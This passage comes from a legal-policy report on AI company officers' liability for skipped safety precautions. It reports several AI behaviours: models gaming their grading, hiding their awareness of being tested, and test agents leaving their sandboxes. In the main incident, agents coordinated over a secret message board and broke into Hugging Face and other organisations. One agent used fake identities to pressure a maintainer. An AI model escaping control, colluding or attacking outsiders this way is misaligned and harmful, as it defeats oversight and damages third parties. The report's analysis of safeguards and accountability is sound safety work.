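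People can also watch what an agent does and approve its riskier steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this essential in some safety-critical uses, but it is impractical when a model makes decisions quickly or talks to millions of users, and people tend to trust automated systems more than they should. Software can also monitor agents, and Google reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage its monitors in tests designed to tempt it. In rare cases during training, however, the model tried to game its own grading.

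Some error rates for monitoring have been measured, mostly by developers using data that outsiders can't see. The limits of monitoring are better known than they were a year ago. There is no agreed standard for how much misuse a monitor must catch or how quickly someone must act on a warning.

### Reading a model's internal activity

If a model's words can mislead, a developer can try to read the calculations behind them, which researchers call interpretability. These calculations produce long lists of numbers, called activations, that contain information about what the model is doing but that a person can't understand just by looking at them.

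*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of a model to translate its activations into English. One copy turns the activations into a description, and the other tries to recover them from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered activations are close to the originals, so the description has to contain information about them.

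Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The method uncovered cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods. Finding such cases helps with a serious problem in testing, because a developer can give less weight to good behavior when the model seems to have known it was being tested. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to identify what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with the translations did better than those without them.

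However, nothing in the training directly rewards a description for being true or understandable. A description could help recover the numbers and still mislead a reader. A laboratory can count the bacteria that survive in pasteurized milk, but there is no similarly direct way to check a sentence about what a model believed.

Probes are simpler tools that look for one particular pattern in the activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies shortcut-taking and that probes can detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. Shone and Dunlap tested an even simpler method that reads individual neurons, the small units inside a network, and needs no additional training. It detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained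 on labeled examples.

Lindsey says Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. His team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and toward safety work that can produce useful results within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

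An executive at another company who had not used these tools could cite Lindsey's statement in her defense, since it shows that one of the leading teams in the field doesn't consider them dependable. The statement would count against an executive who had relied on them alone. But it doesn't excuse ignoring them, because a tool that is too unreliable to be the main defense can still catch what the other safeguards miss. By the four tests this is the least mature of the techniques, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and versions of the tool for public models, so outsiders can try to repeat the work.

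### Limits on access

A developer can restrict who uses a model, what they may use it for, and what the model can access. Completely withholding a model from the public fails only if someone steals the parameters or the model escapes the developer's control.

Partial limits on access are less certain to work. A trusted-access program, such as Fairwind in Google's safety report, depends on the developer recognizing impostors and on honest customers protecting their accounts. No developer appears to have published how often its program lets in the wrong person.

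"Sandboxing" limits the model instead of the user by running an agent in a closed environment where it can't, for example, post on the internet or change files elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this effective, but an agent that has to book flights or repair a live website can't do its job in a sandbox. People can also set up the sandbox incorrectly. Anthropic's security incidents included models that reached the internet because an outside company had misconfigured a test environment.

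All these limits depend on the developer keeping the model on computers it controls. Once people can download the parameters, they can remove many of the safeguards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes fundamental constraints on how well anyone can protect such models. One developer's limits also don't apply to another's models. In October the best open-weight model (one whose developer releases the parameters or plans to) scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 58 for the leader. Withholding a frontier model may therefore only delay people's access to something similar elsewhere, though that matters more for public policy than for an officer's defense.

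### Several safeguards at once

Developers combine safeguards because each one has gaps. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese so that the solid part of one slice covers a hole in another. How much protection the combination gives depends on whether the safeguards have the same gaps.

If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, the chance that an attack gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. But if the same 5% of attacks gets past all three, accounting for half of each safeguard's misses, the combined miss rate is about one in 20. Each safeguard still misses 10% when tested separately, so a developer that multiplied the separate rates would underestimate the combined miss rate by a factor of about 50.

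Safeguards will probably share some failures. Developers often build filters from models that resemble the one being protected, and may train both on similar examples, so an unusual attack may work on both. In Anthropic's self-assessment method, the same model answers the request and judges it, so a prompt that gets the model to help may also lead it to judge the request harmless. A skilled attacker will test attempts against the whole system and keep only those that get past every safeguard. If nobody at the company has thought of a kind of harm, none of its safeguards will have been designed to catch it.

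One safeguard can also weaken another. In Google's accident, a penalty meant to improve the model's behavior made its written reasoning less useful for monitoring.

Safeguards don't all have the same gaps, however. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. Safeguards of different kinds probably share fewer weaknesses. A clever prompt may fool both a model and its filter, but it won't get past an identity check or connect an offline sandbox to the internet.

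A developer can measure how much the safeguards' weaknesses overlap by running the same attacks against each safeguard separately and then against the whole system. If the combined failure rate is much higher than the product of the separate rates, the safeguards share weaknesses. An officer who wants to show extraordinary care should ask for the combined rate, because the individual safeguards could score well in either of the systems in the example.

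The table below rates each technique by the four tests. None passes all of them.

| Technique | Main evidence | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Training for good conduct | xAI measured failure rates of 0.00 to 0.02 in chat, but 0.30 on harmful agent tasks | Partial: outsiders can repeat some results, but new attacks keep appearing and no regulator has set an acceptable rate |
| Filters | Attack success fell from 86% to 4.4% in Anthropic's 2025 test | Closest to mature: measured rates and a well-understood trade-off, but few outside checks and no agreed standard |
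| Tests before release | Two OpenAI models took over a simulated network in every completed run | Fairly mature for some capabilities, immature for conduct because models can detect tests |
| Monitoring of conversations and actions | Self-assessment flagged 78% of what a stronger classifier flagged, with 1% false alarms | Partial: measured by the developer on private data, and often too late to stop the answer |
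| Monitoring of written reasoning | Unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11.2% to 36.4% in Google's accidental experiment | Immature: training can spoil it, and it may work less well on newer models |
| Reading internal activity | It revealed unspoken awareness of testing in Claude Opus 4.6 | Least mature: Lindsey does not yet consider it a primary line of defense |
| Limits on access | Withholding a model keeps the public from using it, unless someone steals it | Dependable for complete withholding, but the failure rate of trusted-access programs is unknown |
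| Several safeguards together | Self-assessment found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed | Immature: developers seldom publish how far the failures overlap |

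## Could OpenAI have prevented the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI could very probably have prevented the break-in. The simplest way would have been not to restart the test after its agents had taken control of one of OpenAI's internal services days earlier.

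No court has ruled on the break-in, so any verdict under the officer cases or the other legal tests is a prediction. The public record is unusually full, though. OpenAI's August 26 postmortem, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), explains what the company thinks went wrong, and a technical report from the same day gives the dates of the warnings. Three outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks, also looked into the break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so most claims about what would have stopped the agents are the company's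 own.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on July 16. By then, the company had reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public. The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came on July 19.

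### Six weeks of warnings

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access it was not supposed to have. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the hacking test. The staff on call advised that they did not need to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical report.

On July 5, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders rebuilt the service, blocked the flaw and reported it to the vendor. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day and inside Hugging Face's systems by July 11.

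The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although the responders to the June alert had already identified it. OpenAI's technical report concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its postmortem uses "should have". "Should" comes closer to admitting negligence, but a prosecutor using the officer doctrine would need only "could", because the doctrine is about power to prevent a violation.

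### Five precautions

| Precaution | Known and available? | Earlier warning? | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the test off after July 5 | Yes | Late May, June 27 and July 5 | Delay to an internal test |
| Monitor the agents' written reasoning | Yes, OpenAI already did this for most internal coding agents | The same three warnings | More computing and staff to answer alerts |
| Use more of the safeguards that customers get | Yes, in OpenAI's products | The same three warnings | A less complete measure of what the model can do |
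| Remove or flag impossible tasks | Partly, since nobody knew exactly which were impossible | The test's creators had said that some might be | Possibly losing some of the hardest tasks |
| Isolate the agents more strictly | Yes in general, though the flaw they used was new | The agents had already got out through the same service | Major engineering work and delayed research |

Of OpenAI's omissions, the lack of monitoring most resembles Hata's missing wire cage. OpenAI had a monitoring tool but did not use it on this test. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may overstate the tool's usefulness, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what the agents had done. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and they had let the test continue after the June alert. OpenAI now expects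 staff to pause the activity if they cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes.

OpenAI turns off its hacking filters in these tests because it wants to know what a model can do without them. That is a good reason to remove the filters, but a weaker one for omitting other protections, such as standing instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions. In early experiments, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. If that reduction had applied evenly, about seven of the 700 attackers would have remained. Seven would probably have achieved much less, because the agents relied on one another's discoveries, but they might still have got in. Better wording alone might not have been enough either, since Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions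 already told agents to use only one specified weakness in the target program.

The apparently impossible tasks mattered a great deal. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Removing all 198 would have weakened the test, because some may only be very hard, and a test of a stronger model needs hard tasks. OpenAI could instead have rewarded agents for reporting that a task seemed impossible, and it is now training its models to make such reports.

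Stricter isolation would have been the most expensive precaution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive, begun in April, that included blocking all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. So at least one rival thought this kind of work feasible before the break-in, though its security drive overlooked tests run by outside contractors. OpenAI says its own repairs came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". It also committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

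OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presumably had the authority to order all five precautions. Authority was less clear below him, and the company has since promised to spell out who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. That confusion might help excuse an engineer who was on call in June, but not a chief executive who could have cleared it up. Stopping the test was also physically easy. On July 19, responders began shutting it down within six hours of the alert and had blocked it completely by the next day.

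### OpenAI's best case

OpenAI can fairly say that nobody had seen anything like this. It calls the break-in the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization, and attributes it to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". It had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped through flaws that even the vendor did not know about. Other testers also commonly turned off safeguards to measure what a model could do.

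After the July 5 incident, OpenAI's staff closed the hole, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw by the next day, which is roughly what a competent security team does after an ordinary intrusion. The warnings they had seen were about cheating and an outage inside OpenAI, not an attack on another company. Those events are much easier to connect after the break-in, and the majority in *Bemba* warned judges about that kind of hindsight.

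This is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI should have predicted an attack on Hugging Face, but a poor one to the charge that it should have expected its agents to get out again. Staff had seen agents reach the internet in May, and by July 5 they knew that agents had taken over an internal service. Closing one hole is a sensible response to an accident, but these agents were looking for holes. As with Starr's mice, OpenAI did not have to know exactly where the agents would go.

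### How the legal tests would probably come out

The officer doctrine applies only if a statute defines the violation, and American computer crime law generally punishes intentional access. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. So suppose a statute had made it a violation for a developer's model to enter another company's computers without permission, regardless of intent.

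An officer in Altman's position would probably lose under the officer cases. He had the power to keep the test shut down, which would have stopped these agents whether or not any monitor worked. If the warnings never reached him, his ignorance would not help him, just as it did not help Dotterweich. A court following Chief Judge Caffrey would have trouble finding extraordinary care when the test restarted two days after a serious compromise was discovered, with no one monitoring the agents' reasoning.

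The case would be closer under Judge Gruender's reading, which requires the officer's own negligence. A prosecutor would have to show that a reasonable chief executive would have set rules for stopping dangerous tests, or would have asked about the July 5 incident before anyone restarted them. OpenAI's admission that it should have responded earlier does not establish what its chief executive should have done.

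The gross disproportion test gives different results for different precautions. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a careful person on July 6 would have seen a 20% chance of the agents escaping again and doing $20 million of damage to outsiders, for an expected harm of $4 million. If costs become excessive at between two and ten times the benefit, the company would have to spend up to $8 million if necessary to remove that risk, and perhaps up to $40 million. Leaving one internal test off until monitoring was ready would very likely have cost less than this limit. Rebuilding the whole research network and delaying the company's largest training run might have cost more, though the limit would be higher if the company also had to count the chance of a much worse escape.

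Under the commander cases, if they covered machines at all, the same chief executive would probably not be liable. He had effective control, and prosecutors could name a specific measure, as the *Bemba* majority required, namely not restarting the test without live monitoring. But as a civilian he would be liable only if he had consciously disregarded clear warnings, and warnings that never got past the security team would not count. The manager who approved the restart would be more likely to be liable, since that person presumably knew about the July 5 compromise.

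### The contractor's open connection

OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests for the same problem. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. The earliest incidents dated back to April. Anthropic later counted a fourth incident, and a much wider scan found no others as severe.

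These intrusions were much easier to prevent than OpenAI's. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environment, had left the connection open. Checking the connection before each test or reading the records afterward would have exposed the mistake. Anthropic identified all three incidents within about a day of starting its review, which suggests that it could have found the first one in the spring if anyone had looked. Anthropic had reached two victims by July 30, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

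An officer could not safely blame the contractor. Starr was not excused by blaming his janitor, and forgetting to change a setting is an ordinary failing. Anthropic did not try to shift the blame. It wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its own, and later admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense.

Meta disclosed a similar intrusion on August 5. One of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside company's service after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access. A spokesperson for Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and denied that the model had escaped from a sandbox, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

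Two days later, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask who at Meta may approve running a model with fewer refusals, whether staff monitored the test live, and exactly when each event happened (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). The dates matter because of OpenAI's announcement on July 21. If Meta's model broke in before then, Meta could say that no developer had yet reported such a thing. If it broke in afterward, Meta would have to explain why it had not checked its own tests first.

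### Four days' notice

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could less easily make that argument, because its incident with Claude Mythos 5 took place between July 25 and 28, starting four days after OpenAI's announcement. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

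The institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It had also turned off the developers' hacking filters, but had no system for monitoring the runs in real time. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it was too slow to revisit that judgment. After its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on July 28, staff ended every run within an hour.

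The institute could have paused its exercise while it considered the news from OpenAI. This would have delayed it by a few days. Four days is not long to rethink a testing program, but Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's first announcement, when its review found signs of trouble. That announcement was about agents escaping from a closed environment, which the institute's agents did not do. But it also described models "going to extreme lengths" to pass a test (OpenAI, 2026), which was more dangerous where agents already had internet access.

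### What later officers can no longer call a surprise

John Park's warning letter was about a warehouse that his own company ran. News of a competitor's failure is weaker notice, because the competitor may use different models and different precautions. In a case like *Bemba*, a court might treat that news as evidence of only a generic risk. The officer cases are stricter. Under *Dotterweich*, an AI executive could hardly claim that she had no opportunity to learn about a break-in that made headlines around the world. After Anthropic's disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two such reports in nine days did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was "no longer hypothetical".

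After the July 21 disclosure, a developer running hacking tests could no longer claim it had no reason to expect an agent to attack an outside company. After the July 30 disclosure, it also had reason to check whether its contractors' environments were really offline, and Irregular's other clients had especially strong reason to. OpenAI's postmortem also included warnings about impossible tasks and about agents working together without permission.

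On August 31, Anthropic published the practices it now asks of outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards. It asks them to keep the internet off by default and verify this before every test. They are also asked to confirm that the tasks are solvable, state the limits as instructions, and run a monitor that ends the exercise if a model breaks those limits. Other developers do not have to follow this list, but it would be useful evidence for a prosecutor. If a developer's AI agents got out through an unchecked connection in October, the responsible officer would have trouble arguing that she knew of the danger but not of any remedy.

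She could still claim to have been surprised if her agents did something of a different kind, or if they got past all these precautions. She would need records showing that the precautions were in place when the test began. She would also need to show that either nobody at her company had seen the early signs or someone with the power to stop the test had acted on them.

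## What do AI laws now require, and what would count as proof?

The main AI safety laws in Europe and the United States require developers to look for risks, reduce some of them, and follow written rules that the developers mostly draft themselves. None of these laws makes it a violation for a model to cause harm, so a developer can comply with all of them and still release a model that hurts someone.

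A prosecutor therefore could not use these laws to convict the head of an AI company just because its model did damage. The laws still matter to her defense because they determine many of the records that she or her accusers could later present as evidence.

### Europe's two duties

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to do everything feasible, but only for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires developers to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through adequate design. They must add controls for risks they can't eliminate, and any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

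On its own, the phrase "technically feasible" would exclude cost from consideration, as *Donovan* did for cotton dust. Legislators considered a stricter duty to reduce risks as far as possible but dropped it. Developers have some room to argue about expense because the rest of the article covers only risks they can "reasonably" reduce and calls for "an appropriate balance" in the measures.

The condition about remaining risk could be harder to meet. If the risk is still unacceptable after a developer has made every feasible reduction, the developer may not sell the system, so the Act treats stopping as an option. In most cases, though, the developer is the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

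Developers must also test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A company that sets a limit of one failure in 10,000 before testing can't easily decide afterward that one in 1,000 is acceptable.

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 an amendment moved the start date for most stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

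The leading chatbots run on general-purpose models, which come under a different article if they pose systemic risk. That article requires developers of such models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*), but does not specify how far they must reduce a risk. By definition, a systemic risk can spread "at scale" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*), so one bad answer to one user would probably not qualify, but a fault that millions of users could trigger might.

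This duty has applied since August 2025, and regulators have had the power to enforce it since August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). They can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The fine falls on the company, not its officers.

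### Three American states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold. The framework must describe how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, decides on releases and manages risks from its internal use of a model.

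The company chooses most of what goes into its framework. If it then breaks that framework, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed $10 million, according to a State Assembly analysis.

The amended version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The difference could matter a good deal, because it is hard for a company to violate a vague framework.

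On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact an AI safety law and the first to require a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside evaluations but dropped the requirement before passing their laws, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

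| Law | What the developer must do | Start date | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" to an acceptable level | December 2027 or August 2028 | Omitting a feasible reduction, or leaving too much risk |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | Failing to assess or mitigate |
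| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework, and report serious incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | Breaking the framework, misleading the public or not reporting |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, but report within 72 hours | January 2027 | Much the same |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly audit | January 2027, with the framework and audit from January 2028 | The same, or having no audit |

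The state laws are also narrower than their titles suggest. They deal with "catastrophic risk", which means the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a model that escapes control, or certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. The Florida State University shooting had far too few victims to qualify, even if ChatGPT's advice had made it possible.

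California's legislators wrote that public safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but they put this in the introductory findings, where it carries no penalty.

### Bills that would go further, or less far

CSIS found that the AI laws that have passed mostly resemble what the industry was already doing, and that the strictest bills have failed. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. As of June 2026, none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included such a kill switch. A pending bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, at least refers to the idea in its title.

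The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would create federal rules on safety frameworks and yearly audits. The largest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. This goes further than the state laws, under which an auditor mainly checks whether the company kept its own promises.

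The verifiers' standard would still require less than everything feasible. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Suppose a model brings $10 billion of benefits and $4 billion of expected harm, and a $100 million safeguard would halve that harm. The model would meet the standard without the safeguard because its benefits already exceed the expected harm. Learned Hand's formula would require the safeguard because it would prevent $2 billion of expected harm for $100 million.

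The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who willfully defied the order, or directed others to, could go to prison for up to ten years. None of the three state laws provides for prison. But an officer would face this penalty only for deliberate disobedience, which liability under *Park* does not require.

As of early December 2026, there was no sign that Congress had passed the bill. Unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. If it did pass, it would probably displace much of the three state laws, because it would stop states from imposing their own duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports.

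Illinois SB 3444, by contrast, would shield a developer from liability if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill would protect such a developer even if it had carelessly missed an easy precaution. The law that Illinois did enact, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, includes no such shield.

### Would obeying these laws be a defense?

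The new duties in all three state laws add to existing legal duties rather than replace them. A developer that followed its framework perfectly could therefore still lose a negligence suit, and its officers would have no immunity if legislators later made some harmful output a crime.

Compliance is also weak evidence that a company did everything feasible, because compliance depends on what the company promised. Suppose Minoru Hata had published a plan to scare birds away with noise and had carried it out. He would have complied with a law like California's even if birds were still eating the rice. A developer can also change its promises, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

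Compliance with Article 9 would be better evidence, because it requires the developer at least to consider which risk reductions are technically feasible. A judge would still want to see how thoroughly the developer had looked for them.

An officer who had to show extraordinary care would do better with evidence of precautions that no law required. Every large developer must now have a framework, so having one is ordinary.

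### Records made before the harm

The most persuasive records are those people made at the time, before they knew the outcome. The most useful is probably a signed decision to release a model or restart a test. It should show who decided, what they had read, which warnings were unresolved and what would make them stop.

OpenAI decided to restart its hacking tests on July 7, for example. A memo from that day would badly damage an officer's defense if it recorded that live monitoring would be ready within a week but nobody wanted to wait. It would help her defense if it recorded that staff had tried the monitor and found that it missed nine attacks in ten.

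A company should keep the same kind of record for every serious precaution it rejects, including the expected benefit, the cost and any trial results. The record may well prove that the company knew of the danger, which may worry its lawyers, but without it an officer has little besides her word to show that she considered the alternatives.

Test records need to show the exact version of the model, how many questions the testers asked, how they chose them and how they graded the answers. Without those details, a claim of extensive testing is almost worthless as proof. The records should also include the failures. Logs of what the model did after release can then show whether the tests were realistic and whether anyone acted on the alerts.

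California's law also makes it harder for an officer to claim she was never told about a danger. Large developers must let safety staff report catastrophic dangers anonymously, and must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Anyone a report accuses is excluded from receiving it. Quarterly sharing may be too slow, since the break-in at Hugging Face came only about six weeks after OpenAI's first warning.

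An outside audit is better evidence than a company's own account, but its value depends on what the auditor examined. In Illinois, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must see unredacted documents. The auditor must also assess whether the company has named senior people to run its controls and given them real power. That assessment would be useful to a prosecutor because the officer doctrine depends on who had authority, but it would be less useful for judging whether a filter worked.

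Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would leave a fuller record. They would report at least every six months and list any corrective actions they thought necessary, and the developer would have 14 days to describe its response. An officer who turned down a recommended safeguard could hardly claim later that nobody had thought of it. But verifiers might recommend too much. A verifier could lose its license if a model it had approved proved unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, so it would have a reason to recommend almost everything.

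### Arguing that one system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. Operators of British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written them for decades. A safety framework, by contrast, describes how a company will treat all its models.

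For OpenAI's hacking test, the main claim might have been that the agents would not harm outsiders. Three smaller claims could have supported it: the agents could not reach the internet, a monitor would notice if they did, and staff would then stop the test. By July 6 none of the three was safe to assume, and anyone who had to write down the evidence for them would have struggled to recommend a restart.

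A safety case works only if its writers are willing to conclude that the system is unsafe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for so long. They had left about 40% of the hazards open.

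An AI developer could easily repeat that mistake by collecting only the evidence that supports a launch it has already announced. Its safety case would be more credible if a second team were paid to attack it. A court should also give the safety case more weight if the company has ever canceled or delayed something because of one.

### When a European court presumes a defect

A person hurt by a model usually has none of these records. To address this, the EU's new product liability directive lets victims ask a court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence if they present enough facts to make their claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

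The court must presume that the product was defective if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. A breach of Article 9 would probably count as failing such a requirement once that article applies, but breaking a voluntary promise would not.

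The directive also helps victims when the technology is so complicated that their case would be excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure. They then need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, but it will need good records to do so.

Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine and the developer has kept no logs. The presumption for failing to disclose evidence may not apply, because the developer has no logs to disclose. But the missing logs make the victim's case harder to prove, which is an argument for applying the presumption based on difficulty of proof, so keeping no records is a poor strategy for the developer.

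An American criminal court could not presume an officer's guilt this way, because the prosecution must prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. Prosecutors can still obtain the corporation's records through a grand jury order, because a corporation, unlike an officer, has no right to refuse to incriminate itself.

### How a framework can hurt its author

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to provide live monitoring for every internal test in which agents could attack computers, but then runs one without it. The attorney general could seek a penalty for the broken promise. If the developer had told the public that it was following the framework, that statement could be a separate violation, unless the developer made it in good faith and with reasonable grounds.

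The promise would do more damage in a dispute over feasibility. A company that commits to a precaution comes close to admitting that the precaution is possible, so its chief executive would find it hard to argue that she was powerless to take it. Broken commitments also weaken a claim to have taken care, as happened to the DeCosters when the judge found that they had not taken all the measures they said they had.

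This gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that writes "we will apply appropriate monitoring" is much safer in court than one that writes "we will end any test within 30 minutes of an unresolved alert", although the second promise is far more useful to everyone else. American courts reduce the problem somewhat because they generally treat a company's internal rules as evidence of reasonable care, not as the legal standard. Otherwise a company could be liable merely for missing a target that its competitors never set.

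Legislators could reduce it further by setting a minimum that every framework must meet, so that a developer could no longer protect itself by promising almost nothing. The FRONTIER Act would direct the Commerce Department to set such a minimum.

### Judging a decision after the disaster

Even excellent records can look damning to someone who knows that harm followed. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this effect of hindsight in an experiment published in 1995. They asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood, and 24% said it should. They gave others the same evidence about the risk but told them that the city had skipped the precaution and a flood had followed. Of this second group, 57% thought the city had been negligent. Warning people about hindsight bias made almost no difference.

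Whether a filter would have stopped a harmful answer is a factual question that experts in an officer's trial can properly answer with tests run years later. But whether a highly vigilant officer would have installed that filter depends on what she could have known at the time. Lawyers should keep the two questions apart, because a convincing answer to the first can make the second seem obvious in hindsight.

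One remedy is to show independent experts the company's file only up to the day of the decision, without telling them what happened next, and ask what they would have done. If most of them would have restarted the test, the officer's decision looks much more defensible. Their answers would not settle a case under *Park*, since a whole profession can be too lax, but they would be better evidence than the opinion of an expert who already knows the outcome.

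Another approach is to count the false alarms. Suppose a developer gets 400 similar alerts a year, and one of them precedes a break-in that does $20 million of damage. A jury that hears only about that alert will wonder how anyone could have ignored it. If pausing a test costs $20,000, pausing for all 400 alerts would cost $8 million a year and would clearly have been worthwhile. If a pause costs $100,000, the total would be $40 million, and the developer's decision not to pause would look more reasonable, at least under a test that counts cost.

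Under Rule 407 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence, a party generally can't use a defendant's later safety improvements to prove negligence or a defect. Without this rule, a company might hesitate to fix a problem for fear of seeming to admit fault. But a judge may admit the improvements to prove that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes that it was. An officer who claims a precaution was impossible is disputing its feasibility, so the judge may let the jury hear how quickly her company fixed the problem afterward.

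## Should officers of AI companies be held to this standard?

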